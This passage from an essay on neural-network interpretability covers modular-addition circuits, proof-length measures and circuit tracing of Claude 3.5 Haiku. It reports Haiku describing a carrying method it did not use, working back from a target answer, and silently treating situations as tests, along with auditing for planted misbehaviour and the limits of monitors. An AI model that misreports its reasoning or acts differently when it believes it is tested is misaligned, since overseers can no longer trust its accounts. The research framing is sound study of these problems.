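| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| Lead of the right answer | 0.38 | 1.60 | 3.50 |

The network that adds modulo 113 uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Five are enough because the number needed for the correct answer to score well above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved this for frequencies chosen at random.

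### Testing the account

The network's internal activity rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed, which was the first clue to its algorithm. A calculation called a Fourier transform can rewrite any table of numbers as a sum of waves with different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embeddings, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial size, and the rest of the network made significant use of only five.

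They then checked the final formula against the network's scores. The network produces 113 scores for every pair of inputs, more than 1.4 million in all. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), each with its own frequency w and fitted weight, explained 95 per cent of the variance in these scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's even reduced the error on unseen pairs.

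The most direct tests were ablations, which remove parts of the computation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Removing the ten signals that the final step reads from the neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, raised the loss to 5.27. That is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

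A person who knows only how to add couldn't answer these what-if questions about the mechanism. Someone who knows the algorithm can predict that deleting frequency 14 will harm the network's performance and that deleting frequency 15 won't.

The account also helped to explain the delayed jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues calculated two further losses for copies of the network from different points in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it keeps only the five frequencies, and it falls as the algorithm forms. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs without those frequencies, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although accuracy on unseen pairs barely moved. The jump came afterwards, while the network was losing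 what it had memorised, so the algorithm was in place before anyone could have noticed it from the outputs.

Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' outputs contain cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and that 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency. They didn't show how the neurons turn their inputs into these outputs, and most of the later disagreement is about this middle step of the computation.

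### The same answers by another route

In most of the cases so far, people knew only part of the data. Here anyone can write out the whole table of 12,769 sums, and every network that has learned the task gives the same answers. They can therefore predict all of such a network's outputs without examining it.

But networks can compute the same table with different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described the Clock, and reported that some networks use a different one, which they called the Pizza.

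The Pizza algorithm also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The line from the centre through this point depends only on the sum of the two numbers. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to, as if the circle were a pizza cut into slices. The score is

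score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. When they are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre, so it is hard to tell which slice the midpoint is in. The table compares four sums that all equal 2 modulo 7, using one circle.

| Sum | Clock: score of 2 | Clock: best rival | Pizza: score of 2 | Pizza: best rival |
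|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 4 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 3 + 6 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Both algorithms choose 2 every time, but a Pizza network has a much smaller margin on 3 + 6 than on 1 + 1.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. In one network, they had fixed attention so that it always gave the two numbers equal weight. When they left this network with only one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. In another network, which could adjust its attention, the scores depended much less on how far apart the numbers were. The researchers suggest that attention matters because the Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which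 ordinary neurons compute easily.

Varying how much the network could adjust its attention moved it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks in between may have used a mixture of the two. Many networks seemed to use neither. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that mastered the task had clearly circular embeddings, and some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

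### One algorithm after all?

Later researchers have argued that the Clock and the Pizza are less different than they seem. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network with fixed attention, which should have been a Pizza. Yet the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in its scores and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent. They traced this to a second wave in nearly every neuron, weaker than the main one and at twice its frequency, which raised the score of the right answer where the Pizza alone would leave it low. The Pizza formula almost perfectly fitted the part of the neurons' output that comes from taking absolute values, so the network contained a Pizza and a correction that made its scores look like a Clock's.

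McCracken and colleagues describe both algorithms as versions of a more general one, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder rules out most of the candidates, and each frequency in the networks acts like a remainder. A neuron is active only when the answer belongs to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and combining several circles leaves one answer that fits them all. The theorem doesn't apply to a prime number such as 59 or 113, which can't be split into smaller factors, so McCracken and colleagues call the algorithm approximate.

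They compare this to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with a queue or a linked list. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza could still be different ways of carrying out the same plan. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) deny even that difference in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded a Clock and a Pizza published by Zhong and colleagues, then examined the signals entering all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the Pizza's midpoints should. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. The one exception was a different kind of network, which receives the two embeddings side by side and whose points formed a doughnut shape.

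Part of this disagreement comes from looking at different stages of the computation. Zhong and colleagues classify a network mainly by its final scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look at what enters the neurons. Yip and colleagues found that a network can produce Clock-like scores even when its neurons receive midpoints. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the original account is wrong about how the network combines the two numbers, but right about the circles, the key frequencies and the final formula. The circles are the best-supported part, since *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies of modular addition that found them.

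The rest of the disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm includes. The two rent programs from the beginning give the same rents by different arithmetic. They too are one algorithm if all that matters is that they combine area and distance, but two if the order of the steps matters.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Researchers who disagree about how well they understand a network need a measure that doesn't rely on anyone's impression. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the length of a proof that the model is accurate. Someone who understands the mechanism should be able to write this proof without checking every input, because they know which inputs they can treat alike, and a better understanding allows a shorter proof.

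They tested this on a simpler task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 small transformers, which were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The networks give larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each step up in size, and then copy the number they attend to. They wrote 102 kinds of proof that used this knowledge to different degrees, and measured each proof's length by the number of calculations a computer needs to run it.

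| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The first proof requires no understanding of the network. The second is about four million times shorter, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points weaker. This was possible because the researchers could show that a network that handles certain simple lists correctly must also handle the more complicated ones. The third proof is shorter still, but its guarantee is much weaker. A proof with no calculations is always available but guarantees nothing, so a good explanation has to allow a proof that is short and gives a strong guarantee.

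Truer explanations did better on this measure. Some of the short proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of a number. Among the 151 networks, proofs of the same length tended to guarantee higher accuracy for those where this was closer to the truth.

Yip and colleagues used the measure on the unexplained step in modular addition. Earlier researchers could confirm what the neurons do only by running them on every input, which by this standard shows no understanding of how they do it. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve:

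∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle. Each neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and contributes one thin rectangle under the curve at its own angle φ. The sum of the rectangles approximates the area under the curve. The right-hand side is the Clock score. Multiplying it by the Pizza factor, which is the same for every neuron, gives the network's actual scores.

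When the researchers ran all the inputs, the neurons' sum differed from the integral by only 3 to 5 per cent. Their short proof could guarantee only that the error was below 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. They take this gap to mean that they don't fully understand why the approximation is so good. The rectangles are uneven, and their errors partly cancel in a way they couldn't capture in a short argument.

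Gross and colleagues met a similar difficulty. A network contains many small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for the possibility that the errors they cause all add up. The guarantee can therefore become very weak even when the real errors are tiny. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up. If so, a weak guarantee may not mean that the researchers have missed part of the algorithm.

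The measure fits Wilkenfeld's view that better understanding goes with a more compact representation. But a computer carries out the calculations, and a proof that is short for a computer can still mean little to a person. Gross and colleagues say that their proofs gave them no fundamentally new insights into the networks. The measure is therefore better for grading an explanation than for showing that someone has understood it.

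### What makes an explanation mechanistic

The study of how networks compute their outputs has become a field of its own, mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it broadly, as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a stricter definition, under which an explanation must meet four conditions:

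- It is model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the larger software system around it.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows the process step by step from input to output without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that a test could show it to be wrong.

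They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the activity inside the model, layer by layer. "Add the numbers and keep the remainder" is perfectly faithful to the behaviour of the network that adds modulo 113, but none of its steps can be found inside the network. Nanda and colleagues identify where the cosines are and predict what will happen if someone removes them, so their account is much more explanatorily faithful, though it had a gap at the neurons.

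Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the best explanation depends partly on who wants it, because people bring different concepts to a network and need different amounts of detail for different purposes. Modular multiplication shows why the concepts matter. When researchers used the waves that suit addition to analyse networks trained on multiplication, they found nearly every frequency in use, and the algorithm looked much messier. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses such a network with waves suited to multiplication, and only a few frequencies remain, so the mechanism had looked complicated because of the waves used to describe it. The network turns multiplication into addition by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 3 is 3¹ and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3¹⁺³, or 3⁴, which is 4.

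### Many explanations for one network

Even when people agree on the terms and the purpose, several explanations may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could try every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program could do this, for example, by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

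Researchers usually look for a mechanism in one of two ways. Some first find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then work out what its neurons stand for. Méloux and colleagues found many such parts that made no errors, and several consistent interpretations of each. Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for its intermediate values inside the network. They test a match by changing one of these values in both the network and the algorithm, and checking that both outputs change in the same way. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms, and each matched the network perfectly in several places.

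Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result about the second approach in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To compare an algorithm with a network, researchers need a map from the network's patterns of activity to the algorithm's values. They showed that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Such a match is worthless as evidence, because a powerful enough map can supply the structure that the network was supposed to contain.

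The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers already do this by assuming that networks represent things linearly, so that one can read off a value by adding up neuron activities with fixed weights. Nanda and colleagues found their cosines and sines this way, so the theorem doesn't undermine their result. But Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of a match doesn't require linear maps, and that without this restriction there is no principled way to trade a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Any assumption about how networks encode information therefore needs its own evidence. Proof length might help, since a proof that relied on a complicated map would have to include checking that map, but it doesn't settle how much accuracy to give up for a shorter proof. Allowing only simple maps also wouldn't address everything that Méloux and colleagues found, such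 as the many different parts of one network that each compute XOR perfectly.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. An account of modular addition has to fit more than a million scores and hold up under many ablations. A false account is therefore less likely to pass, but more than one account still could. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the work of Nanda and colleagues to other mathematical operations, including ways of reordering a list. McCracken and colleagues report that another group examined networks trained under identical conditions to reorder lists, found a different algorithm, and rejected the earlier account.

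Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has a single ideal explanation, given by its own internal computations, and that researchers' explanations can come more or less close to it. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether uniqueness matters. Researchers who want a unique explanation could adopt stricter criteria or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, while others could accept any explanation that lets them predict or control the network.

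Whether someone needs to know if a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm depends on what they want to predict. Deleting a key frequency would damage the network's performance under either account, so someone who only wants to disable the network can use either. But the two accounts differ on whether the network's margin is smaller when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, so someone who needs to know which sums the network would get wrong with a little noise has to find out which account is right.

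## A large language model doing addition

The network that adds modulo 113 does nothing else, so researchers could check their account of it on every possible input. A large language model learns to add while learning to continue text, and it uses the same weights to write poems and answer medical questions. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "36+59=" to 95. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to addition and other tasks. Anthropic released Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight model, and far more capable models now exist.

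A language model receives text cut into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and predicts the next token. Like the small network, Haiku is a transformer, but it has many layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each token. Both add their results to a list of numbers kept for each token, and later layers use that list.

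### A readable stand-in for the neurons

The steps were hard to describe neuron by neuron because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the blocks of neurons using more readable units. These units are internal features, patterns of activity that researchers take to stand for something, such as "this number ends in 6". The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token.

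The activity of the features in one layer is

a = JumpReLU(Wx)

where x is the running list of numbers at that layer and W is a set of weights. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. An active feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a)

The first sum measures how far the transcoder's output ŷ is from the neurons' real output y in each layer. The second adds a penalty for every active feature. Here d stands for the feature's output weights, and the researchers choose λ and c. Because tanh levels off, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the transcoder keeps the penalty low by using few features at a time.

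Putting the transcoder in place of the neurons gives a replacement model that is a rough copy of the original. For a smaller, 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases, after easily predicted tokens were excluded. For Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each step and holding attention at the values it had in Haiku. The corrected copy produces exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the two work the same way, because the corrections would produce it even if the transcoder were useless.

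### From features to a graph

Once attention is fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

contribution of s to t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. If "ends in 6" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a later feature, it contributes 3 to that feature's input. An attribution graph shows the active features, the prompt's tokens, the corrections and the candidate outputs as points, and the contributions between them as arrows. Unlike Shapley values, which divide an output directly among the input features, the graph also shows the steps in between.

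Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning keeps the points that most affect the output. This typically cuts the number of points by a factor of ten and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. The result may still contain hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

### Two routes to 95

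Researchers usually label a feature by reading passages of text in which it is active. For addition, they instead ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted on a grid where each feature was active. A feature that responds to the sum appears as a diagonal stripe, and one that responds to last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots. The plot describes the feature completely on these problems.

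The graph for 36 + 59 contains a route that estimates the size of the answer. A feature for "add something near 57" feeds into one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds into "the sum is near 92". Meanwhile, another route finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Suppose "near 92" covers 88 to 97. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so together the two routes give 95.

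The features in the middle work like entries in a lookup table, and the model can't do without some such step. A feature's input from the sum x + y is a contribution g(x) from the first number plus a contribution h(y) from the second. Whatever g and h are,

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If a feature is active whenever a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second exceeds a threshold, it can't be active only on sums of 5. When it is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, their two totals together exceed twice the threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, and the feature is also active on a sum of 4 or 6. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore can't be computed directly from the two numbers in this way.

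The graph describes the corrected copy, so the researchers tested it by changing activity inside Haiku itself. They set groups of features to the negative of their original values and recorded the output.

| Features reversed | Haiku's output |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| "Ends in 6" | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 91 |
| "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | spread over a range of about 5 |
| "Sum ends in 95" | spread over a wider range |

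Reversing the last-digit features disrupted that route and left the estimate of size mostly intact. Reversing the size features did the opposite. This is good evidence that the routes are largely separate. The specific wrong answers are harder to interpret. An output of 98 would make sense if the model had used 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but by the same reasoning the next row should show 92 instead of 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers.

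The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no sums. One is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku has to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, and 59 + 36 is again 95. When the researchers swapped this feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who knew the lookup feature only from arithmetic could have predicted that change, which makes this a better test of the account than another sum would be.

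### The method Haiku gives when asked

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its answer was the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced how the model produced 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The answer correctly includes the memorised sum of 6 and 9, but it leaves out the estimate of size and includes a carrying step that they did not find.

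They attribute this to Haiku having learned the two skills in different ways. It learned to describe addition from descriptions in its training text, and it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right. Nothing required the description to match the mechanism, so Haiku's answer is better evidence of how people describe addition than of how Haiku does it.

A person who believed the answer could still predict Haiku's correct sums, but not what would happen if the size features were missing. In another case Lindsey and colleagues studied, Haiku's written working contained an intermediate value that the model had derived backwards from a target answer. A reader who trusted the working would get the order of the steps wrong.

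### Numbers on a helix, or a collection of rules

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had already examined addition in language models that anyone can download. They described the models' method as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules that each push the output towards certain answers. One neuron might respond when the sum lies in some range, and another when a number has a particular remainder after division. No single rule gives the answer, but the right answer satisfies more of the rules than any other answer does.

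Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) first studied how models represent individual numbers. They found that a number's position in the model's internal activity tracks both its size and its place on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Moving along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Models could then add numbers by adding their angles, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition, with the circle that repeats every 10 giving the last digit.

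Nikankin's and Kantamneni's groups both studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and versions of Llama 3, while the Anthropic researchers studied Haiku and their own 18-layer model. Differences between the three accounts could therefore come from differences between the models, except where the first two groups examined the same one.

Ameisen and colleagues think the accounts mostly agree. Many of the features they found are rules of the kind Nikankin's group described, and the lookup features add the connections between rules about the inputs and rules about the sum. They also see the two routes in Haiku as coarse and fine versions of the calculation on circles. For example, a neuron that responds to last digits can be described either as a rule or as a thresholded sum of waves.

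Some important features in Haiku respond to numbers that start with 9 or with 95, and waves don't describe these well. Keeping only the line and the circles preserves much, but not all, of a model's performance. But Ameisen and colleagues concede that their transcoder may not have split the calculation in the simplest way, and that some of its less important features may be by-products of an underlying periodic pattern. The accounts still differ on whether addition is one procedure carried out imprecisely or a set of rules with no overall procedure. As with the Clock and the Pizza, the answer depends partly on how much detail an algorithm includes. The evidence from Haiku favours the rules, since hardly any feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

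### What the graph leaves out

An attribution graph covers one prompt. For addition, the researchers could go further by restricting the analysis to features active on the 10,000 sums and examining all the direct connections among them. Most of these connections made sense. For instance, features for "ends in 5" received input from features for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8". Outside this narrow set of problems, the same calculation connects millions of features that are never active together, and Ameisen and colleagues found most of the connections hard to understand.

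Fixing attention also leaves part of the mechanism out of the graph. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Other gaps come from the transcoder. On a prompt asking for malicious software in scrambled spelling, correction terms rather than readable features accounted for nearly all the activity on the scrambled words, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder can also reproduce the results of the model's steps accurately but misrepresent how the model gets them. On a prompt about capital cities, a version confined to single layers showed a chain of seven steps through features for Copenhagen,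 while the cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. Merging makes the graph easier to read and uses fewer active features, which training rewards, but the original model may take the longer path.

The researchers measured how much such problems matter by changing features in both Haiku's stand-in and the original model. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The discrepancies grew with each further layer. The researchers' tests of particular diagrams are also fairly coarse, since they usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where this had the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues add that their way of intervening guarantees that some internal effects agree with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

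Before they had the plots, the researchers mislabeled the lookup feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. They ask how much worse such mistakes must be for features related to refusing requests, where there is no grid of 10,000 cases to correct them. A sensible-sounding label is also weak evidence, because related methods find interpretable features even in networks with random weights.

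Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and say that even these cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internal features, reports that several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. More people can now check the method, but a graph of one prompt still doesn't explain the model as a whole.

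### Predicting a language model from explanations

Haiku's account of its own addition was wrong about the mechanism, but an explanation like it could still help people predict what a model will do. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether models' explanations do this in 2023, and called the property "counterfactual simulatability". Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

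They scored explanations by how often such expectations matched the model's real answers. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored poorly, and explanations that people found more plausible were not more reliable. *ALMANACS*, from the same year, had another language model make the predictions. Averaged over its topics, none of the explanation methods it tested did better than giving the predictor no explanation. The models tested are now long out of date, so these papers matter mainly for the test they introduced.

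Experiments from 2025 and 2026 focused more on what happens inside a model. Ameisen and colleagues used attribution graphs to predict how much removing one feature would change another, and their predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.72. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of individual neurons. The researchers tested the descriptions in several ways, including using them to simulate a neuron's response to text, and concluded that neurons are predictable from brief descriptions. Predicting one neuron's response is much easier than predicting an answer that thousands of neurons contribute to.

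Another approach translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language without tracing the steps that produced it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first, V, turns h, a list of numbers representing internal activity, into a written description. The second, R, turns the description back into numbers. Training reduces the difference between h and R(V(h)), so the description has to contain much of the information in h.

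The researchers used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test even when its output didn't mention one. They also gave the method to AI agents investigating a model that its developers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the descriptions did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the data used to train the misbehaviour.

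This is evidence that explanations can help another model learn something true and useful about a language model, though not every description need be true. Training rewards the pair for recovering the numbers, not for descriptions that a person would interpret correctly, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods. Investigating a model is also easier than predicting its answers to arbitrary new questions, because an investigator can test a suspicion by running the model.

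### Whether to seek the whole mechanism

In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He thought recent advances had put the field on the right track. By the end of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from a similar goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda (who led the study of modular addition) and other members of the team said they would choose problems important to the safety of advanced AI and judge their methods by measurable progress on them.

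Anthropic's team has now made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts. It now prioritises work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers need to investigate misbehaviour that has already occurred, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Lindsey also thinks that a complete account has proved difficult and that translating internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

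One argument against seeking a model's full mechanisms is that a person couldn't use a description that large. Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025 that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe Haiku's mechanisms faithfully. Another argument is that many practical questions need much less detail. Someone who wants to know whether a model is treating a conversation as a test doesn't need to know how it adds, or even every step that led it to treat the conversation that way.

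But some of the difficulty may come from the tools. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had been wrong to think they must untangle a network before studying it. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish that earlier view. The best-known evidence for it was a neuron in Inception, the image network behind the husky classifier, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape they share.

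Cammarata argues that most such neurons start with one job and grow related ones. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of cases have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related ones. These figures depend on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as a single job, and Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

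Researchers at Anthropic found support for part of it the following month. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a question about the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. It adds "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

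If this holds for the most capable models, researchers could trace circuits through the real neurons and avoid the errors of a replacement model. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found neurons less interpretable than transcoder features on every measure they used. The newer results may differ because the researchers judged neurons partly by their effects, but researchers still need to compare the two approaches directly on the same tasks.

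Even if a person could understand each neuron, there might be too many to follow how they combine. Tigges and colleagues found that keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer raised one model's prediction error by 2.9 per cent. In a pseudonymous forum post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But because the largest model has so many more neurons, it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

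*Media Monitor* records similar doubts. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. There is no agreed way to measure that percentage, but it is a useful contrast with Cammarata's 90 per cent, which counts neurons with a recognisable function rather than computations that anyone has explained.

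The case for continuing is that partial methods answer only the questions somebody thinks to ask. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on, and cites progress in finding circuits that are simpler and rigorously faithful. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recalls an older hope that understanding mechanisms would let researchers anticipate problems in situations unlike the training data. Similarly, researchers in the pneumonia project discovered the problem with asthma by reading the rules.

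Practical methods are already useful for finding problems. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models with additional training. Showing that a model has no hidden behaviours is much harder. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if their methods found nothing wrong, this would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, because the methods might well have missed the part that mattered. A more complete account of the mechanism would make a negative result more informative. Better monitors would too, but only for the kinds of behaviour that researchers had already tested them on.

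## Explanations that come out the same for an untrained network

Some methods produce sensible explanations of networks that have learned nothing, and people tend to accept an explanation if it makes sense. A network starts with random weights, and everything it learns about its task comes from the changes training makes to them. Researchers can therefore test a method by applying it to a trained network and to a network of the same design with random weights. If the two explanations are much the same, neither contains information about what the trained network learned.

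A method that fails this test may still correctly describe something else, such as the input or the network's design. Passing the test proves little, because a method that drew a different meaningless pattern for every set of weights would also pass.

### Saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this test on saliency maps, heat maps like those that Colin and colleagues showed to people. Most of these maps start from the gradient

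E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the image and S is the classifier's score for one class, so that each pixel has its own value. Other methods modify it:

| Method | How it makes the map | Did the map change with random weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses the gradient as it is | Yes |
| Gradient × Input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | The signs did, but the outline remained |
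| Integrated Gradients | Averages the gradient on the way from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the images | The signs did, but the outline remained |
| Grad-CAM | Uses gradients at a late layer, which gives a coarse map | Yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Works back from the score to the pixels, setting negative gradients to zero at each ReLU | No |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the previous two maps together | No |

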